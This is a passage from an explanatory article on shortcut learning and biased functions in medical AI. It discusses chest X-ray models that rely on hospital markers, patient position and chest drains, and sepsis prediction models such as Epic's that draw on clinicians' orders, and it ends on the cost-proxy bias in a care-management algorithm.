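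The most direct evidence came from swapping the side markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one while leaving the lungs alone. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (13.85 in log odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much. This meets the standard for demonstrating a shortcut because the cue changed while the disease stayed the same, but the published figures are for one pair of images.

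The models had made some use of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained another type of network to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The pneumonia and COVID-19 models probably both combined some real signs of disease with cues about where the images came from.

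According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative cases. Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether an image property such as sharpness or contrast separates the positive from the negative images in a dataset. Both properties separated the images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other cues.

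### The patient's position

Patients who can stand usually have a chest X-ray taken from back to front (posterior-anterior). For those too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed and take the image from front to back (anterior-posterior). The direction changes the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades, so the image gives some indication of how ill the staff thought the patient was.

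DeGrave and colleagues found that the shoulders tended to be at the top edge of COVID-19 images and slightly lower in negative ones. When they moved the shoulder region of a negative image to the top corners, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, more than with nearly all random patches of the same size. They had already excluded patients lying on their backs, so even a fairly uniform set of images still contained a difference in position that the model could use.

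A shortcut based on patient position is harder to detect than one based on a hospital's marker because many hospitals position patients in similar ways. The difference in shoulder position, for example, occurred in both the mixed-source and the Valencia datasets, so it could have raised the models' scores on the external test as well as the held-out one. Networks could also recognise the view and the patient's sex in images from new hospitals, and either could serve as a shortcut wherever it is correlated with COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that an external test alone is not enough.

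Zech and colleagues also point out that a pneumonia model could learn to give every portable X-ray a higher score. This would work in any hospital that reserves portable machines for its sickest patients, but it would fail for a patient with early pneumonia who walks into the radiology department. Doctors on the ward would learn little from the score that they did not already know.

Developers can look for such patterns before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that summarises a collection of X-rays and flags images for people to check. The paper names patient position and text annotations as common shortcuts.

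### Chest drains and other signs of treatment

After inserting a chest drain, hospitals repeat the X-ray to check that the lung has expanded. Reports on these later images often still mention the pneumothorax, so labels taken from the reports remain positive. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that positive labels on images taken after treatment are a known problem in ChestX-ray14.

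*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on an existing DenseNet-121 model trained on that collection. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and saw that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. He then recorded, for each test image with a pneumothorax, whether a drain was present.

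| Test images with pneumothorax | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | not given |

Patients with a drain are already being treated, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill. An emergency department sees many patients before anyone has inserted a drain, so the model's AUROC there is likely to be closer to 0.77 than to 0.87. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, about 0.91 rather than 0.87, and the paper does not explain the difference.

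These results show a biased function, because the model's errors fell mainly on untreated patients. They are weaker evidence that the model relied on the drain, since a model can do worse in a subgroup without using a shortcut. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% found only 90.0% of subtle fractures, which are harder to see. Pneumothoraces without a drain may likewise have been smaller or fainter.

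Later studies tested the effect of drains more directly. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined an unexplained gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The gap was statistically significant before the researchers balanced the data for drains (p < 0.001) but not afterwards (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut caused much of the gap, though the non-significant result does not rule out a remaining difference.

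Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, controlled how often chest drains appeared with pneumothorax. They selected training images from CheXpert, a public chest X-ray collection, so that a drain was visible in 75% of images with pneumothorax and 25% of those without. In these images, the odds of pneumothorax were nine times as high with a drain as without one. A DenseNet-121 trained on them had an AUROC of 0.995 when the test patients with pneumothorax had a drain and the others did not, and 0.23 when this was reversed.

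An AUROC of 0.23 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Faint or small pneumothoraces could lower the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so by far the most likely explanation is that the model relied on the drain, or on something that closely accompanies it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how strongly an ordinary model would rely on drains. CheXpert has no drain labels, so Kina and Petersen used another DenseNet-121 to detect the drains and kept only the images it classified most confidently. This favours drains that such a network can easily detect. On a second dataset, where people had labelled the drains, the AUROC was 0.991 when the presence or absence of a drain matched the label. When it did not match, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance but is not a reversed ranking.

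### Digital pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories increasingly scan so that software can analyse them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, attributes differences between sites partly to fixation (chemical preservation of the tissue), section thickness, staining, scanner optics, magnification and image compression. Ink can also leave a trace, as it does on photographs of skin lesions.

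These traces correlate with the diagnosis when laboratories handle different kinds of patient. The 2025 protocol for a prostate cancer system, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, describes how this can happen. The researchers selected groups of patients in different ways and scanned their slides on different instruments, so each scanner had its own mix of cancer grades. A model could learn that slides from one scanner tend to be high-grade. It would then do well on validation slides with the same pattern but badly on slides without it. The protocol describes this as a risk to guard against and does not report that the system learned this shortcut.

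Some shortcuts in pathology come from the tumour itself. Many models are designed to predict biomarkers (molecular features, such as gene mutations, that guide treatment) from an ordinary stained slide, which would be quicker and cheaper than a genetic test. The University of Warwick's March 2026 statement *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* summarises an analysis of such models on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

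The statement's main example is a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model trained to find BRAF mutations may learn to recognise the appearance of MSI instead. Some invented figures for 1,000 tumours show how well this can work:

| | With MSI | Without MSI | All tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
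| BRAF mutation | 60 | 51 | 111 |
| No BRAF mutation | 90 | 799 | 889 |
| AUROC of a model that detects only MSI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

As with the two hospitals, the AUROC of 0.72 comes entirely from telling two groups apart, here patients with and without MSI. The model wrongly flags the 90 patients who have MSI without the mutation and misses the 51 who have the mutation without MSI. Patients in either group could receive the wrong treatment if doctors relied on the model instead of a genetic test.

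The Warwick researchers tested for this pattern by measuring the models' accuracy within narrower groups, such as patients with MSI or patients with high-grade breast cancer. Accuracy fell substantially, which indicates that part of the overall score came from telling the groups apart. The test does not show exactly which visual feature a model used, and the statement does not give the size of the fall.

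They also compared the models with predictions based only on tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks. For certain biomarkers, the models were just over 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, so the models added only about five percentage points to the accuracy a doctor could have reached without them. According to the statement, the technology could still help with research and with deciding which patients to test first.

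Unlike a scanner's trace, MSI is a real property of the tumour and occurs in every hospital. If MSI and BRAF mutations occur together about as often at a new hospital as in the training data, the model will also score well in an external test there, but its errors will still be concentrated among patients who have one without the other.

### What foundation models change

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In medical imaging, it often serves as an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers. A much smaller program, called the head, turns those numbers into a diagnosis. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged, or "frozen", and train only the head. This lets them build a model from fewer labelled images, but any cue the encoder retains is then available to every product built on it.

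Kina and Petersen tested two such encoders, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, in their experiment with chest drains. According to the encoders' documentation, neither was pretrained on the CheXpert images. The researchers froze both encoders and trained a small head on each. They also tried correcting the finished models by separately rescaling the scores of patients with and without a drain to what they would have been if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups.

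| Model | AUROC, drain agrees with label | AUROC, drain disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet-121, corrected | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP, corrected | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| MedImageInsight, corrected | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Before correction, the two encoders did much better than the DenseNet on patients whose drain status disagreed with the label, but their AUROCs still fell by about 0.26 and 0.33. The encoders' pretrained features evidently still contained enough information about drains for the heads to use. Kina and Petersen argue that this is expected, because ordinary training does nothing to stop a head from using such a cue. The test set had only 100 images, so small differences between the models mean little.

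The experiment concerned a drain, which is a distinct object in the image, and did not test whether the encoders also retain information about which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues had found that hospital accounted for more of the variation in their network's internal features than pneumonia did, but that network was much smaller and had been trained on ordinary photographs before X-rays. Pretraining on images from many hospitals exposes an encoder to more variety in staining or exposure but does not require it to discard information about the hospital. A developer can check an encoder by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the hospital from the encoder's output.

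External tests of adapted foundation models are still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%). Only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. The review found no consistent advantage to freezing an encoder or to retraining part or all of it, so developers cannot assume that either choice will deal with a shortcut.

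### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A successful probe shows that the encoder's output contains the hospital. It does not show that the diagnosis depends on it. The difference is easiest to see with a linear head, which multiplies each number from the encoder by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w · z + b

The head computes a score s = w · z + b, where z is the list of numbers for an image, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and s is in log odds. If taking the same patient's X-ray at hospital A instead of hospital B would change z by d, the score would change by w · d. A probe can identify the hospital if d is large and consistent enough, but the head relies on the hospital only if w · d is not zero.

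For example, suppose z contains two numbers: a, the strength of a lung sign, and h, which is 1 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B. One head computes s = 2a and another computes s = 2a + 1.5h. A probe would identify the hospital perfectly in both cases, because both heads receive the same z. Moving the patient from B to A doesn't change the first head's score, but it multiplies the odds of disease predicted by the second head by about 4.5.

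Several of the chest X-ray results show only that a cue was present. The network that identified the hospital in 99.95% of NIH images was trained for that task, and its success does not prove that the pneumonia models used the same information. Similarly, the COVID-19 networks could recognise a patient's sex, and COVIDx images differed in sharpness and contrast, but neither finding proves that a model used those cues for diagnosis. The marker swap did show reliance, because changing the marker changed the model's output.

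A cue that is easy to detect may do little harm as long as it does not predict the label in the training data. Zech and colleagues built artificial datasets in which pneumonia was either equally common at Mount Sinai and NIH or more common at one of them. Images from the two hospitals looked just as different in the balanced dataset as in the uneven ones, so a model could still tell the hospitals apart. But with 5% prevalence at both, the hospital no longer helped to predict pneumonia, and the AUROC was almost the same on the pooled test (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732).

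Kina and Petersen's correction shows that, conversely, a model can encode a disease even when its performance suggests it has learned nothing about the disease. The correction raised a DenseNet's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.23 to 0.73, using only the model's scores and each patient's drain status. It could not have added information about the lungs, so the scores must already have contained that information, masked by the much larger effect of the drain. In the two foundation models, the corrected AUROC was higher when the drain disagreed with the label than when it agreed. This suggests that the correction went too far and made a drain count against pneumothorax.

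A probe that finds no cue does not prove that a model is safe either. The probe may be too simple to find a cue that a more complex head could use. An image property can also harm a model's performance without being encoded. For instance, slight blur in an X-ray may erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, and the model will then miss the pneumothorax even if it has no internal feature for blur and uses no shortcut. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that training encourages deep networks to ignore nuisance differences between images, which makes it hard to identify badly served groups by sorting images according to a network's internal features.

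## Health records that reveal what clinicians already suspect

A chest drain in an X-ray shows that someone has already found and treated the collapsed lung. Most entries in an electronic health record also reflect staff judgement, because a doctor or nurse saw a reason to order the blood test or start the drug. A model trained on such entries can score well by repeating that judgement, often too late to help the staff.

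### What a test order gives away

Every laboratory test adds three facts to the record: that someone ordered it, when they ordered it, and the result. Only the result measures the patient's body. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared the three in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, the presence of an order was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where the researchers could compare them. Someone who orders a blood count at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient, whereas one taken at ten may be part of a routine check.

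A model can score well using only the fact that a doctor ordered a test. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors who suspect it often measure lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found lactate orders in 77.6% of hospital stays with sepsis. Suppose doctors also order the test in 10% of other stays, a figure invented for illustration. A rule that flags every stay with a lactate order would then have a sensitivity of 77.6% and a specificity of 90%. Its AUROC, which for a yes-or-no rule is the average of the two, would be 0.84. Yet the rule would give the doctor who ordered the test no new information.

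Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. A lactate order, like a patient's position in an X-ray, is a cue in many hospitals, so a model that relies on it can also do well in an external test. The model fails when staff need a prediction before anyone has ordered lactate.

Agniel and colleagues showed that the record contains this information, but not that any particular model relies on it. D'Amour and colleagues tested for that reliance in a recurrent network, which processes a patient's record in time order. The model predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. When the researchers shifted the entries to a different time of day and removed blood tests outside a basic panel, some predictions switched between low and high risk. Versions of the model that differed only in their random seed changed their predictions for different patients, another case of underspecification.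 The effect of the time shift is easier to interpret, because removing blood tests also removes real measurements.

### When good care hides the risk

Treatment can also distort the outcome that a model learns to predict. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a case from the 1990s in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers built several models to estimate which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, but they had usually gone straight to intensive care.

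Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, that 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, and that intensive care prevents two-thirds of those deaths. The records will then show a death rate of about 7% for patients with asthma. A model that predicts 7% is accurate as long as these patients go to intensive care, so it will pass a held-out test. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home, their death rate could be 20% or higher.

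The most accurate of the 1990s models was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could not check what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 14,199 patients. It adds up separate contributions from each input and from some pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect asthma's contribution and remove it. This model also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

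### One patient with sepsis

The timeline below follows an invented patient. The gaps between each order and when the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis are the medians from Kamran and colleagues' study. Real patients vary widely, and the first order was more often for a lactate test than for antibiotics.

| Time | Event | Could an alert now change care? |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The patient arrives with a cough and a fast pulse | Yes, nobody suspects sepsis |
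| 10:30 | Breathing quickens and blood pressure drops slightly | Yes, this is the best opportunity |
| 12:05 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics | Very little |
| 12:14 | The doctor orders a blood culture, to look for bacteria | Very little |
| 12:17 | The doctor orders a lactate test | Very little |
| 13:00 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | Very little, treatment has begun |
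| 20:00 | The patient moves to intensive care | No |

A score calculated at 12:30 can draw on all three orders, so it may be very accurate. Researchers who date the onset of sepsis to 13:00, when the patient meets the formal criteria, will count the score as an early prediction, although the doctor started treating the patient for sepsis at 12:05. At best, an alert at 12:30 might speed up a dose that a busy ward had not yet given.

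### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's records software. Epic built the first version of the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory tests, diagnoses, procedures and drugs, including antibiotics. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic said 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals used the model, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

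Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Epic, found an AUROC close to this range in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, an early evaluation at five Colorado hospitals. They measured 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn the first lactate sample. This may be partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

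In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the model and also evaluated alerts at a score of 6 or more.

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With an alert and sepsis | 843 |
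| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |
| With an alert and sepsis, but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients it missed. The last row is the most relevant to patient care because an alert might have helped these patients. The model flagged about 38 patients for each of them.

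Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, explained that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Singh did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but he thought its definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

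Epic disputed the study's conclusions and objected that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms. The objection does not explain the result. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Hospitals adopted the model without FDA review, so the case is evidence that a vendor's own validation can fail, but not evidence about how well FDA's device review works. Wong and colleagues blamed "loose federal regulations" and the ease of adding such a model to existing records software. They also criticised vendors' reliance on confidential performance documents that had not been peer reviewed. FDA does review some sepsis software, and epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) describes the clearance of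 a different product.

### Scores from before anyone suspected sepsis

Kamran and colleagues later studied a larger dataset from the same hospital, covering 77,582 stays, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took four kinds of order as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then measured the model's performance several times, each time using each patient's highest score up to a different cutoff time.

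| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

For the patient in the timeline, the first row includes every score, the second stops at 13:00 and the third at 12:05. The positive predictive value in the third row is about equal to the share of all patients who had sepsis, so before clinicians suspected sepsis, an alert gave them practically no information about who would develop it.

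Press reports, including one in Becker's Hospital Review, gave a different final figure, 53%, from the University of Michigan news release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. This is an AUROC of 0.53, calculated from scores before the blood culture order. In the timeline, it would include a score from 12:10, when the doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which the 0.47 excludes. Neither figure is the percentage of patients the model classified correctly, since AUROC compares pairs of patients.

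Differences in observation time could have lowered the AUROC, so a value below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the model mistook sick patients for healthy ones. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so they had few scores before the cut-off. Patients who never had sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those with none of the four orders kept all their scores, which gave them more chances of a high one. If each score had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a patient with 12 scores (four hours) would have an 11% chance of an alert, compared with 93% for a patient with 258 scores (86 hours). Real scores are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative.

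The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 also has more than one possible cause. At the time of the first order, the record of a patient with sepsis contained a median of 22 clinical orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria, so the earlier prediction would be harder for any model. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the drop may therefore reflect the earlier stage of illness, and the rest is consistent with reliance on clinicians' orders. Performance was also lower before diagnostic orders (0.49) than before treatment orders (0.55), but diagnostic orders tended to come earlier.

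The study is strong evidence that the model was of little use for early warning in this hospital. It is weaker evidence that the model relied on a shortcut, because the researchers did not test how adding or removing an order in a patient's record changed that patient's score.

### Differences between hospitals

The first version of the Epic sepsis model performed very differently from hospital to hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients.

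*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert in two Houston emergency departments. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. The patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and on low incomes, and the researchers suspected that they differed from the patients in Epic's development data. They did not test whether this caused the poor result, so the cause is unknown.

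### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

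The largest test so far covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they used only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. The first version, running in the background at the same sites, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before onset and also did worse than the new one before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is good evidence that the model improved, but most alerts were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

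The definition of sepsis still depends on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as infected only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counts as not having it, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Staff could also see the alerts during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that later confirmed it. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. The study also left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count result yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

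Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained second version of the model silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, which avoided the problem of visible alerts. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two other official definitions. About two-thirds of the 198,494 encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of these involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. As with the two hospitals that differed in prevalence, part of the overall figure comes from telling two very different groups apart, in this case patients who were admitted and patients who were not.

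Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, discarding scores produced after clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference, but discarding those produced after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. At the same time, a measure that depends on the prevalence of sepsis improved. This suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so the drop in AUROC does not prove that the model relied on lactate orders.

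The unit of analysis matters as much as the cut-off. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model at three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly prediction, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly results are closer to what ward staff experience. Wong, Currey and colleagues found higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.85, when they assessed individual predictions over 12 hours, but their sites had retrained the model.

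### Whether the alerts help patients

Epic's main defence is that the model improves care, whatever its AUROC. In 2021, the company cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In 2024, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These results are compatible with Kamran and colleagues' findings, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could still speed up treatment if it also reached a nurse or pharmacist who could act on it. But Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

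A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared outcomes in one health system before and after Epic's model became visible to clinicians. The first period had 86,884 encounters and the second, from August to December 2024, had 14,254. The researchers trained models on the first period to estimate what would have happened in the second without the alerts.

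| | Observed | Expected without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 1.21% | 1.82% |
| Prolonged stays | 5.56% | 7.95% |
| Patients given antibiotics | 43.52% | 47.04% |

All three differences favour the alerts, and the fall in antibiotic use is evidence against the concern that false alarms lead to overtreatment. But the study had no comparison group during the second period, so other changes in patients or care could also explain the differences. The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Deaths were a third lower than expected, and sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. If that share held in this health system, the alerts could account for the whole difference only by preventing nearly every death involving sepsis.

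## Biased functions from the wrong target, faulty labels and patient group

Epic trained its first sepsis model to predict billing codes as a proxy label for the disease. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of what they want to predict. A model can predict a proxy perfectly and still be biased if the proxy tracks illness less closely in some patients than in others. This bias doesn't require a shortcut, because the model predicts exactly what its developers trained it to predict. Faulty labels, an uneven mix of patients in the training data and a single decision threshold can also concentrate errors in particular groups of patients.

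### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The algorithm allocated places in a programme and was not an approved medical device. Tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

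The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared the scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

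The two results are consistent because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as difficulty with transport or childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

An example shows why accurate predictions don't help. Suppose each unit of illness costs $1,000 a year in group A and $700 in group B. The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, and the model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

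| Units of illness | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| 9 | $9,000 (admitted) | $6,300 |
| 12 | $12,000 (admitted) | $8,400 |
| 13 | $13,000 (admitted) | $9,100 (admitted) |

Patients in group A get a place at an illness level of 9, while patients in group B have to reach 9,000/700, or about 12.9. A patient in group B with an illness level of 12 is therefore turned away while a healthier patient in group A gets in. Neither a held-out test nor an external test at any hospital with the same spending gap would reveal this fault, because both would compare predicted cost with actual cost.

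Hiding the group from the model would help only if the other inputs did not reveal the spending gap. If illness were the only input and the two groups were alike in size and illness, the model would predict $850 per unit of illness for everyone and admit both groups at about 10.6. The real algorithm had no access to race, but it had each patient's past costs, which already reflected the lower spending.

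The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of illness, because patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the measured one. Physical measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

### The effect of changing the label

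Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same inputs and changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in held-out data.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
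| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also reduced that group's share of total spending, so the manufacturer had some reason to choose cost if the programme's purpose is to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which makes avoidable cost or illness a more natural target.

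The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The simulation started with the commercial algorithm's top group and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until the gap in health disappeared. The figure indicates the size of the gap, but none of the retrained models came close to 46.5%.

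Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selection by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the choice of label caused most of the bias, since the inputs and training process stayed the same. The study does not report whether patients received better care as a result.

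### Labels that repeat doctors' omissions

Labels can be faulty even when developers choose the right target. Public chest X-ray collections mostly get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook disease more often in one group of patients, more of that group's sick patients will be labelled as healthy in the images the model learns from.

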